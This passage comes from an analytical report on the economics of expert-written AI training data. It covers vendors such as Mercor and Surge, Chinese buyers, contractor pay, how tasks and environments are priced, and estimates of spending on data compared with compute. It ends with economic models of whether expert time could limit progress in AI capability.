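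In March 2026 hackers attacked Mercor through its software supply chain. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (硅星人, 2026), a Chinese report on the data industry, puts the leak at four terabytes. Meta, a large customer, suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) treats the breach as a reason for caution about the company's valuation. Still, Mercor's run rate passed $2 billion without Meta.

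Developers also do some of the work themselves. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building an in-house data team to reduce its reliance on Surge, Mercor and Handshake, and that xAI has hired its own tutors since it began. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. A developer that hires its own experts doesn't pay a vendor's margin and doesn't have to tell an outsider what it is training for. If the subject is AI research, it may already employ the best experts. None of this spending appears in vendors' revenues, so a fall in those revenues wouldn't necessarily mean developers were using less expert time.

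Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen companies that build environments, is often a startup's first customer, and wants many competing suppliers so that prices fall. If so, those startups' investors are paying for part of Anthropic's training data. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers.

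Mercor forecasts that AI developers will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with the rest coming from AI startups and large companies that want to test or train models for their own work. It made this forecast for investors during a fundraising round, and AI developers are still the main buyers. Palazzolo notes in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that developers have also cut their spending on data from time to time.

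### Chinese developers

Chinese developers buy from some of the same American vendors. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a 2026 Forbes report that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with US data-labeling firms. The estimate is secondhand, from two entrepreneurs who told Forbes they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. If it is right, each developer spends a little over $80 million a year on average. The figure covers data labeling in general, and Forbes gave no separate amount for environments.

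An investigation by the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine companies, including Mercor, Surge, Turing and Invisible, to work for Chinese developers. ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these environments contributed a great deal to both companies' models. The Information reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and is seeking more Chinese customers.

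Chinese investors are also funding local vendors. UniPat, a company less than a year old, was reportedly discussing a $300 million investment at a $2.5 billion valuation in September 2026. 硅星人 reports that developers now calculate the return on the data they buy, train models with and without a dataset to see whether it helps, and blacklist vendors whose data is poor. The blog bayesiansapien (2026) relays AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that Chinese developers found the data industry's quality relatively poor and often preferred to build environments themselves, and that their researchers spent a meaningful amount of time doing so.

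### What experts earn

The average expert working through Mercor earned $85 an hour in October 2025, according to Contrary Research, and some specialists earned as much as $200. Surge had built its business on less specialized work at around $30 an hour. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, collects the hourly rates that vendors post on their public job boards and calculates each vendor's median. The table gives the highest and lowest of those medians for four fields between November 7 and December 4, 2026.

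| Field | Highest median | Lowest median | Vendors compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Some vendors hire mainly in countries where pay is lower, which explains part of the gap. But large differences remain among jobs open to US residents. For law, medicine and finance jobs combined, Surge's median was $300 an hour and Volga Partners' was $24. In the typical kind of work, the highest-paying vendor offered a little over four times as much as the lowest-paying. A "finance" job may involve checking invoices or building a model of a merger, so the advertisements don't show that vendors pay such different rates for the same skill. For mathematics and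 science jobs open to US residents, the median across all vendors was $90 an hour, close to Mercor's average.

Advertised pay is also a poor guide to what people earn over a month. Dzieza's feature begins with Katya, an unemployed writer who answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. She gave up when she was asked to interview with an AI, but came back weeks later when Mercor invited her to apply, and then waited several more weeks after the interview for an offer. She joined a project where hundreds of people were writing requests, ideal answers and criteria. She enjoyed the work, thought the pay was good, and had been saving for the first and last months' rent on an apartment. Two days after she joined, the project paused, and a few days later a manager told everyone that it had been cancelled.

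If she worked eight hours on each of those days at $45 an hour, she earned $720. Spread over two 40-hour weeks of being available for work, that comes to $9 an hour. A few days later, on a Sunday evening, she received another offer. The introductory meeting was 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep.

Other workers do better. Dzieza found that people with the right expertise, speed and luck can make "decent money", though Longreads, which reproduces the passage, sums up the work he documents as low-paying and precarious. Workers also spend unpaid time on applications. Mercor's candidates complete a 20-minute video interview and sometimes written exercises, and those it selects go through identity and background checks before they can log any hours. A physician who passes can reuse the result for later projects, so this unpaid time matters most to people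 who get only a few days of work.

The workers bear most of the risk that a project will end suddenly, because vendors classify them as independent contractors. Several lawsuits in California challenge this classification. One, filed in October 2025 against Mercor and OpenAI, alleges unpaid overtime, missed meal breaks and unreimbursed expenses. If courts ruled that the workers were employees, vendors would owe overtime and payroll taxes and might have to provide benefits. Some of the cost of idle time would then move from the workers to the vendors, who would probably try to pass it on to developers.

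### From hours to the price of a task

Refining a rubric often takes ten hours, though that may not be the average. At $85 an hour, that costs $850 in pay, and a vendor with a 33% margin would charge about $1,270. People in the industry describe orders of 10,000 and 100,000 rubrics, which would cost about $13 million and $127 million at that price. The larger order would also take a million hours of expert time, or 500 people working full time for a year.

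The price of a finished task also has to cover the blind solve, the search for loopholes and the tasks that the vendor ends up throwing away. A simple formula is

price = (hours of expert work × hourly pay) / (share of tasks accepted × (1 − gross margin))

The next table applies it to an invented contract-law task. The hourly pay and margin are Mercor's, the ten hours for the rubric come from The Verge's interviews, and the other figures are assumptions.

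| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write the request and the rubric | 10 | $850 |
| Second lawyer attempts the task | 3 | $255 |
| Reviewer reads the model's attempts and corrects the rubric | 2 | $170 |
| Expert pay | 15 | $1,275 |
| Allowance for one task in five being rejected | | $319 |
| Vendor's share, at a 33% margin | | $785 |
| Price | | $2,379 |

Several people Barber and Denain interviewed put the usual price of a task between $200 and $2,000, so this one is slightly above the range. One founder said that $20,000 "would be rare but possible", and that price is cited for especially complex software-engineering tasks. Under the same assumptions, $20,000 pays for about 126 hours of work, or more than three weeks of one person's time, and $2,000 pays for between 12 and 13 hours.

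A $200 task pays for only an hour and a quarter of work, which isn't enough for a lawyer to write a ten-hour rubric, let alone have a colleague test it. Some cheap tasks come from people who earn much less than $85 an hour. Others need less expert work, such as a programming task where the code and the tests already exist. Some are probably badly checked. Quality control is a large part of the price. In the contract-law example, the second lawyer, the reviewer and the rejected tasks account for nearly half of what the experts earn. A buyer can't easily tell whether anyone did this checking.

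硅星人 gives Chinese prices for a related product, recordings of people using software. A record of a user's actions sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a piece of work sells for around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500). These prices are close to American prices for tasks, but the seller may not need any experts, because its customers produce the recordings as they work. The founder of one profitable software company told 硅星人 that a friend at DeepSeek had advised him to stop making products and sell data instead, and that he was tempted.

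### Environments and exclusive deals

An environment can cost far more than a task. Kourabi and Patel put the cost of a website replica at about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a complicated product such as Slack. Most of this money pays for software engineering. Companies hire overseas developers to copy a site such as DoorDash, while lawyers or accountants design the tasks inside it.

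The cost per task depends on how many tasks share the environment. A replica of office software might support several hundred. With 200 tasks, a $20,000 website replica adds $100 to the cost of each one, and a $300,000 Slack replica adds $1,500. A programming environment often contains a single task, but it is relatively cheap to set up. Developers can also reuse an environment for later models. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website replicas. At $20,000 each, these would have cost between $4 million and $20 million.

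Contracts between developers and environment companies are often worth six or seven figures per quarter. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, though its actual spending may have been higher or lower. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy half a million tasks.

The price also depends on whether a vendor can sell the same task to several customers. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. That ratio makes sense if about five developers do most of the buying, because a vendor that sells exclusively to one gives up sales to the other four. For example, a vendor that spends $1,275 on expert pay for a task loses money if it sells the task once for $500, but takes in $2,500 if five developers buy it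 at that price.

A developer that pays for exclusivity gets a task its rivals can't train on, but the industry gets less use out of its experts' time. Five developers can all train on a task that took 15 hours to make if it is sold non-exclusively. Making a separate task for each of them would take the experts 75 hours.

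## Does expert data cost more than computing?

AI developers spend billions of dollars a year on expert data. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that labeling cost 3.1 times as much as computing for leading models in 2024. The estimate depends mostly on which computing they counted.

### The estimate for 2024

Zhu and Kang added up the estimated revenues of data-labeling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. They compared this total with the publicly reported cost of the computing that trained top models of 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3. The labeling revenues were 3.1 times the computing cost. They also report that labeling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They conclude that human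 data will be the bottleneck for AI progress if these trends continue.

The vendors' total revenue can't have grown 88-fold. Scale and Surge alone took in about $1.9 billion in 2024, so growth at that rate would put their 2023 revenue at only about $21 million. But *Feeding the machine* reports that around the start of 2024, Scale was valued at nearly $14 billion and had organized hundreds of thousands of workers. The factor of 88 may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates. If one vendor grows from $1 million to $100 million and another from $500 million to $1 billion, their average growth factor is 51, but their combined revenue grows only 2.2-fold. Zhu and Kang say that the number comes largely from Mercor, whose run rate had recently grown from $1 million to $100 million, and that they don't expect such growth to continue.

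The ratio of 3.1 has a different problem. The vendors' revenues don't match what developers spent on data for the models in the comparison. Scale also labeled data for self-driving cars and online shops, and the vendors had customers who trained none of these models. But the revenues also leave out the experts that developers hire directly. Zhu and Kang use the lower of two estimates of Scale's revenue. With the higher one, from Kourabi and Patel, the ratio would be about 4.

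### Two models at $100 an item

Zhu and Kang support their estimate with two models whose developers published the cost of training and the amount of data. MiniMax-M1, from a Chinese developer, used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 samples for reinforcement learning. At $100 a sample, the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples. At the same price, the examples would cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing.

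The $100 is an assumption about what a person would charge to make one item, not what either developer paid. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that a developer can also get data from another model. They add that if their price were ten times too high, the data would still cost about 3 times as much as the computing for MiniMax-M1 and about 17 times as much for SkyRL-SQL. The computing would cost more only if the price per item were below $3.57 for MiniMax-M1 or below 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL.

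Software can sometimes produce a task for $3.57, which is too little to pay a lawyer to write one. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks drawn from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. A language model worked out how to install each project, and a program checked that the tests failed before the change and passed after it. This left 21,336 usable tasks. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. At $100 each, these would count as about $2.5 million of human data, although the programmers had written the code and tests for their own purposes.

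Both computing figures are also unusually small because they exclude pre-training. The $360 for SkyRL-SQL covers only some extra training of an existing model, since no one can pre-train a useful language model for that amount. The $500,000 for MiniMax-M1 covers only its reinforcement learning.

### The computing before the final run

Even the complete training of a released model is a small part of the computing that goes into it. Before the final training run, a developer tests ideas on smaller models, generates synthetic data, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and that 9.6% of it went to final training runs. For two Chinese developers, the share was 22.6% at MiniMax, which spent $141 million on research computing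 over a year, and 12.3% at Z.ai, which spent $216 million.

The two Chinese companies disclosed their research computing when they sold shares to the public. To work out the cost of their final runs, Denain and Wu started with the number of arithmetic operations in each run:

cost = operations / (chip's peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. A chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, running at 25% utilization, needs about 1.1 million hours for 10²⁴ operations. At $2 an hour, that costs $2.2 million. Within the ranges Denain and Wu consider likely for pre-training, the same run could cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video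 model, Hailuo 02. Without that model, the share falls to about 12%.

If final runs are about a tenth of research computing, then labeling cost about 0.3 times as much as research computing in 2024:

3.1 × 0.096 ≈ 0.3

This assumes that the other developers divided their computing roughly as OpenAI did. With MiniMax's share, the result is 0.7, and with Z.ai's, it is about 0.4. The estimate also assumes that Zhu and Kang counted all of the developers' final runs. If they missed some, total research computing was larger and the ratio was lower.

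A simpler check avoids both assumptions. The combined 2024 revenue of Scale and Surge was about 0.4 times OpenAI's spending on research computing, or about 0.5 times with the higher figure for Scale. Adding the large research computing budgets of Google, Meta and Anthropic would reduce the ratio further. Expert data therefore very likely cost the industry less than research computing in 2024.

Zhu and Kang say in their footnotes that they count only marginal computing, meaning the cost of the final run. That is reasonable for a company that already knows how to train a model and wants to know the cost of one more. But such a company can often reuse its environments, and Kourabi and Patel report that developers also put the records of earlier attempts back into training. A comparison of marginal costs should therefore include only the new data that the next model needs. Zhu and Kang instead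 compare a full year of vendors' revenue with the cost of the final runs.

For MiniMax, the comparison depends heavily on which computing costs are counted. The hypothetical $14 million for M1's data is 28 times the cost of the computing for one stage of training, but only a tenth of what the company spent on research computing in a year.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic planned to spend

OpenAI's budgets allow a more direct comparison. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, the company expected to spend $500 million on training data "this year" and only $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. "This year" was almost certainly 2024, because the projected losses match those in Weinberg (2024), *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026*, which The Information published in October 2024.

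That $500 million was about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Even compared with the cost of its final runs alone, the ratio was about 1 rather than 3.1. The budget may also include more than expert data. The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show* mentions the company's many licensing deals with publishers, and the figures don't show whether OpenAI counted them as training data.

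ForkLog's *Office AI*, which summarizes later reporting by The Information, says that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030. The 2030 figure is 40 times the $200 million to which spending had been expected to fall by the end of the decade. Between the two forecasts, developers had begun buying rubrics and environments in bulk, and OpenAI evidently no longer expected to need less human work as its models improved.

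OpenAI's spending on research computing was also rising. Barber and Denain cite a projection that it would double to $19 billion in 2026, which implies about $9.5 billion for 2025. The $1 billion planned for experts and environments was therefore about 11% of research computing spending, nearly the same share as the year before. OpenAI's audited accounts happen to show about $19 billion of research and development spending for 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), but that category normally includes researchers' pay as well as computing.

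OpenAI has since raised its projection for 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI plans to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027, and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. That leaves an average of roughly $114 billion a year for 2028 to 2030. If OpenAI spends $8 billion on experts and environments in 2030, the ratio will be about 0.07, or lower if computing spending is still growing that year. But OpenAI made the two forecasts at different times and may have raised its data budget since.

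The best-known figure for Anthropic is the $1 billion it discussed spending on environments in the year from September 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025, which gives a ratio of 0.24. Barber and Denain instead compare the $1 billion with OpenAI's projected $19 billion, a ratio of about 0.05, and conclude that computing will still cost far more than environments, even though Anthropic is the smaller company.

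This second ratio is probably too high, because much of that year fell in 2026, when Anthropic was buying far more computing. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on all computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Research made up about 60% of Anthropic's computing in 2025, and the rest went to serving customers. If the split stayed the same, Anthropic was spending about $24 billion a year on research computing by that quarter, and the ratio of $1 billion to that figure is only 0.04. The ratio for the whole year would be between 0.04 and 0.24, if Anthropic spent the $1 billion at all. These ratios exclude the rubrics, demonstrations and preference judgments that Anthropic bought separately.

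### Experts and reinforcement learning

Expert data may be a larger expense relative to reinforcement learning, the part of training that uses most of the new tasks. Mechanize, the startup that makes programming tasks, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during this training. The calculation assumes that the model makes 64 attempts on each of five passes through the task, that an attempt takes 500,000 tokens, and that a million tokens cost $15:

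64 × 5 × 0.5 million tokens × $15 per million = $2,400

A task usually costs $200 to $2,000, which is 0.08 to 0.83 times the $2,400 a developer spends on computing for it. Mechanize uses this to argue against buying cheap tasks. The developer spends $2,600 in total with a $200 task and $4,400, or 69% more, with a $2,000 task. The expensive task is therefore the better purchase if it improves the model more than 1.69 times as much. A broken $200 task can also waste $2,400 of computing.

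An AI researcher who disputes the $2,400 estimate puts the cost of computing between $10 and $1,000, even for a hard programming task. Developers pay less for computing than their customers do, perhaps a third as much, and many tasks need far fewer than 500,000 tokens. By itself, a lower computing cost makes the expert's work look relatively more expensive. Yet the researcher expects developers to spend only about a tenth as much on environments as on reinforcement learning computing, because they have an industrial process for buying more chips and can't increase their spending on good environments nearly as quickly. A few environments may justify a price close to the cost of their computing, but most probably won't be that expensive.

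This estimate of a tenth is a judgment about the near future, not a measurement. It also applies only to reinforcement learning, which was a small part of training at some developers. Kourabi and Patel think that post-training took less than 5% as much computing as pre-training for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and around 5% for Alibaba's Qwen models. If a pre-training run cost $100 million, post-training at 5% would cost $5 million, the same as 2,500 tasks at $2,000 each. Such a developer could spend more on experts than on post-training computing, and the data would still be a small part of its whole budget.

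### The cost of writing the internet

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates a different cost, that of paying people to write all of a model's training text from scratch. It assumes that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. A trillion words would then cost about $2.1 billion. For 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, the paper finds that the text would generally cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the computing used for training.

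The figures are deliberately low. At these rates the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing. However, the method may overstate the cost in another respect, because a developer that had to pay for every word would presumably buy far fewer.

Zhu and Kang estimate what customers actually paid vendors, whereas most of the text in Kandpal and Raffel's estimate comes from the web. The people who wrote it were mostly not writing for AI developers and received nothing from them, and Kandpal and Raffel argue that they deserve compensation. Kandpal and Raffel's estimate matters a great deal for copyright and fair pay, but it does little to show whether developers will run short of specialists, because the text already exists and developers can copy it almost for free.

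### The ratio under each definition

The table also gives the cost share of the data, which is its fraction of the combined spending on data and computing:

cost share = data / (data + computing)

The figures exclude salaries and all other expenses. Several are plans or forecasts, and OpenAI's 2024 figure may include licensed text.

| Data | Computing | Year | Ratio | Cost share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
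| Vendors' revenue (Zhu and Kang) | Final runs of leading models | 2024 | 3.1 | 76% |
| Vendors' revenue, rescaled | Research computing | 2024 | about 0.3 | 23% |
| OpenAI, $0.5 billion | Its final runs, $0.5 billion | 2024 | about 1 | 50% |
| OpenAI, $0.5 billion | Its research computing, $5 billion | 2024 | 0.10 | 9% |
| OpenAI, $1 billion planned | Its research computing, about $9.5 billion | 2025 | 0.11 | 10% |
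| Anthropic, $1 billion discussed, environments only | Its research computing, $4.1 billion to about $24 billion a year | 2025–26 | 0.04–0.24 | 4–20% |
| OpenAI, $8 billion forecast | Its training, about $114 billion a year | 2030 | about 0.07 | 7% |
| One task, $200–2,000 | Reinforcement learning on that task, $2,400 (Mechanize) | 2025–26 | 0.08–0.83 | 8–45% |
| All training text, at replacement cost (Kandpal and Raffel) | Training, including some staff costs | 2016–24 | 10–1,000 | 91–99.9% |

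The ratio that matters most for the question of limits is a developer's spending on expert data to its spending on research computing in the same year. A developer with another million dollars can hire lawyers to write tasks, run more experiments, or make the final training run longer, and any of these might improve the next model. Counting only the final run leaves out most of the computing that competes with expert data for funding.

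At a ratio of about 0.1, doubling OpenAI's spending on experts would cost as much as buying 10% more research computing. Whether that would be a good trade depends on how well computing can replace experts, and on whether the extra money would buy more good work or just raise the price of the same hours.

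## When would expert time limit capability, in economic terms?

The best mix of experts and computing depends on how easily one can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to expert time, a cost-minimizing developer will use about 0.5% more computing per expert hour at an elasticity of 0.5, and about 2% more at an elasticity of 2. Inputs are complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. A fixed supply of expert time can put a ceiling on what computing achieves only if the elasticity is below 1, and even then the ceiling may be too high to matter.

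### A formula with two inputs

The standard way to work this out is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [a × C^r + (1 − a) × H^r]^(1/r)

C is computing, H is expert time, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The number r, which has nothing to do with rewards here, sets the elasticity:

elasticity = 1 / (1 − r)

Y, the effective training input, is the amount of useful training a developer gets from the two together. Capability is a separate quantity and may rise much more slowly than Y. For example, if every tenfold increase in Y adds ten points to a test score, raising Y from 10 to 100 adds the same ten points as raising it from 1 to 10.

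Let a be 0.9, and let both inputs start at 1, so that Y is also 1. Now hold expert time fixed and add computing. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.9/C + 0.1/H)

With ten times the computing, Y is 1/(0.09 + 0.1), or about 5.3. With a hundred times, Y is 1/(0.009 + 0.1), or about 9.2. More computing shrinks the first term in the denominator towards zero but doesn't change the 0.1, so Y can never reach 10.

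| Elasticity | Y with 10 times the computing | Y with 100 times the computing | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 7.4 | 46 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 63 | none |
| 2 | 8.7 | 83 | none |

At an elasticity of 0.25, doubling the developer's computing raises Y to 1.7, which is most of the possible gain. Any further increase in computing raises Y by less than another 30%. At 0.8 the inputs are still complements, but the ceiling is so high that a hundredfold increase in computing multiplies Y by 46. Showing that experts and computing are complements therefore doesn't show that a shortage of experts is close to stopping progress, because that also depends on the size of the elasticity.

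Doubling the supply of expert time doubles the ceiling, from 10 to 20 at an elasticity of 0.5. If both inputs grow tenfold, Y grows tenfold at any elasticity.

### Why a small share of spending proves little

In every row of the table, a developer that spends its money well starts by putting 10% of it into experts. At the starting point, 1% more computing raises Y by 0.9%, and 1% more expert time raises it by 0.1%. The last dollar spent on each therefore adds the same amount to Y only if the developer spends nine times as much on computing as on experts. OpenAI's planned spending for 2025 had about this split. A 10% share is consistent with a ceiling of 2.2, a ceiling of 10,000 or no ceiling.

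The share measures how much a small change in expert time matters today, but it can be a very poor guide to large changes. If the elasticity is 0.5 and computing grows a hundredfold, another 1% of expert time then raises Y by 0.92%, nine times as much as at the start. If the elasticity is 2, it raises Y by only 0.01%.

The share stays the same as the inputs grow only if the elasticity is exactly 1. The formula then becomes C^a × H^(1 − a), known as Cobb-Douglas. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this form for the different question of how mental work combines with physical labor and equipment in technological research. It proposes taking the weight on mental work from labor's share of income in the whole economy. That is convenient when there is little other evidence, but the Cobb-Douglas form assumes from the start that there is no ceiling. Anyone who concludes from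 a 10% share that experts are a minor input to AI is making the same assumption.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula fails for a developer with no expert data. It implies that such a developer gets no useful training whenever the elasticity is 1 or less, but pre-training on web text produces a capable base model without any paid experts. The formula is more believable when an input doubles or halves, and there is little reason to trust its exact results for a hundredfold increase. It also leaves out the developers' own researchers and improvements in training methods.

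It uses one elasticity for every kind of human work, although some kinds are much easier to replace than others. Banerjee and colleagues had one model generate conversations and another choose the better answer, for 1.0 cent per pair for general helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summarization. They estimate that paying people to produce such a preference dataset would cost at least $60,000, enough to buy about 5.9 million of the synthetic helpfulness pairs. If those pairs train a model nearly as well, computing is a close substitute for ordinary preference judgments. A team of bankers who invent a mining company's files and judge advice about its data centers may be much harder to replace.

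The weight a is also fixed, but in practice it may rise as models learn to do work that once needed people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in a model of AI research. In this model, research consists of many tasks that are complements, and only humans can do some of them. Better technology increases the research produced per unit of computing and shrinks the share of human-only tasks.

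The second effect can be large. In a standard model of this kind with an elasticity of 0.5, halving the share of human-only tasks raises the ceiling fourfold, because half as many tasks need people and each gets twice as much of their time. A formula with fixed weights can therefore give a ceiling that models later exceed. For expert data, the question is whether the list of tasks only an expert can do is shrinking faster than computing is growing.

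### A test based on spending

The formula has a consequence that developers' budgets might reveal. Let P be the price of a unit of computing and W the price of an expert hour. A developer gets the most for its money when the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount to Y:

a × C^(r − 1) / P = (1 − a) × H^(r − 1) / W

Both sides also contain a factor of Y^(1 − r), which cancels. Writing s for the elasticity and solving for the ratio of the inputs gives

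H / C = [ (1 − a)/a × P/W ]^s

Multiplying by W/P turns quantities into spending:

spending on experts / spending on computing = [ (1 − a)/a ]^s × (W/P)^(1 − s)

As computing gets cheaper, W/P rises. If the inputs are complements, 1 − s is positive and the experts' share of spending rises too, because the developer still needs experts alongside the cheaper computing. If the inputs are substitutes, the developer switches to computing and the experts' share falls. For example, if the share starts at 10%, a tenfold fall in the price of computing would raise it to 26% at an elasticity of 0.5, leave it at 10% at an elasticity of 1, and cut it to about 1% at an elasticity of 2.

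The last formula doesn't include the size of the budget, so at unchanged prices, spending on experts should grow as fast as spending on computing, whether the two inputs are complements or substitutes. Josh You estimates that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Rapid growth in what developers pay experts is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the inputs are complements.

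OpenAI is the only developer with figures for several years, and most of those are plans. Its ratio of spending on experts to spending on computing was about 0.10 in 2024 and 0.11 in its plan for 2025, and its forecasts imply about 0.07 for 2030. To compare these ratios with the formula, suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the price of computing halves relative to experts' pay every two years.

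| | Ratio in 2025 | Ratio in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Elasticity of 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Elasticity of 2 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| OpenAI's plans and forecasts | 0.11 | about 0.07 |

The plan for 2025 falls between the predictions for 0.5 and 1, which would make the inputs mild complements. The forecast for 2030 falls between those for 1 and 2, which would make them mild substitutes. Neither result deserves much confidence. OpenAI's forecasts of its data spending around 2030 have differed 40-fold, so the last row could easily be quite different in a year.

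A deeper problem is that the formula assumes that the way models are trained doesn't change. The switch to buying rubrics and environments in bulk during 2025 appears in the formula as a fall in a, and even a small fall is enough to hide the true elasticity. Suppose the true elasticity is 2 and the price of computing halves. The ratio should then halve, but if a drops from 0.90 to 0.86 at the same time, the ratio doesn't change and the elasticity appears to be 1.

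The quality of the inputs has changed too. A cardiologist costs more per hour than the generalists of 2022 but may provide more useful training per dollar. If so, expert input has become cheaper even though hourly pay has risen. A chip-hour also yields more useful training as methods improve.

Unlike an hour of labor, expert data also lasts. Kourabi and Patel describe website replicas as one-time purchases. A developer building a collection will spend heavily for a few years and then less, and the falling share of spending will look like substitution.

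The test also assumes that developers can buy as much expert work as they want at the going price. One founder told Barber and Denain that the company would earn more if it could make more tasks at the required quality, and that nothing else was holding it back. If many vendors are in this position, developers may spend less on experts than they would like because good work is scarce. Their low spending would then look like evidence that they can do without experts.

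### The same companies, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied the same cost condition to computing and AI companies' own staff. They asked whether a fixed supply of computing could become the limit instead if AI systems could do AI researchers' work, making research labor plentiful. They did not estimate the elasticity between computing and expert data, but their results show how fragile such estimates are.

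They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. In logarithms, the condition becomes a straight line:

log(computing per employee) = elasticity × log(wage / price of computing) + constant

The slope of the best-fit line is the elasticity, and it was 2.58, which makes staff and computing strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growing size of the best models, because testing an idea on a nearly full-sized model takes more computing every year. When they replaced raw computing with the number of such experiments a company could run, the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra staff are useless without more experiments.

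The answers differ because computing got much cheaper relative to wages while a near-full-sized experiment got more expensive. Some of the data are also very rough. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024, and they assumed that research computing was a third of training computing at every company in every year. They say their results were qualitatively similar in every check they tried, but calculating computing prices differently lowered the estimate of 2.58 to 0.89, which is slightly below 1 and so implies complements.

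The choice of unit matters just as much for expert data. In reinforcement learning, a developer could count its computing in chip-hours or in attempts at a task. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) cites an observation by Epoch AI that the length of models' attempts is growing fivefold a year. Unless the price of a token falls just as fast, each attempt gets more expensive even as chips get cheaper. If experts and attempts are complements, the experts' share of spending should then fall rather than rise. So a drop in OpenAI's ratio to 0.07 by 2030 could mean that computing is replacing experts, or that each expert's task needs far more computing than before.

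### Do cheap tasks waste computing?

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu of Mechanize make the most explicit argument that data and computing are complements in reinforcement learning. A developer with a fixed budget for tasks can buy a few made carefully by engineers or a great many generated by software. The generated tasks tend to be less varied and to give less informative scores. Erdil and colleagues argue that the computing for each task will soon cost so much that saving money on the task itself makes no sense.

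Erdil and colleagues base their case on an estimate of $2,400 in computing per task, or $480 for the 64 attempts in each of five training runs. They used a price of $15 per million tokens, which customers paid in August 2025 for Grok 4, a model from the developer xAI. They estimated that a typical attempt at a demanding task took about 100,000 tokens at that time and expected it to take 500,000 a year later, the length assumed in the $2,400 estimate. With the shorter attempts of 2025, all five runs together cost $480 per task, so they thought it was inefficient at that time to pay much less than about $500 for a task. They predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models.

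Complementarity alone doesn't lead to that price. A Ferrari is useless without good tires, and good tires still cost a small fraction of the car. The right amount to spend on a task depends on how much better it gets with more spending. Suppose that a task costing q to make improves the model in proportion to q^k, and that the computing for it costs c. A budget of B pays for B/(q + c) tasks, so the total improvement is

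B × q^k / (q + c)
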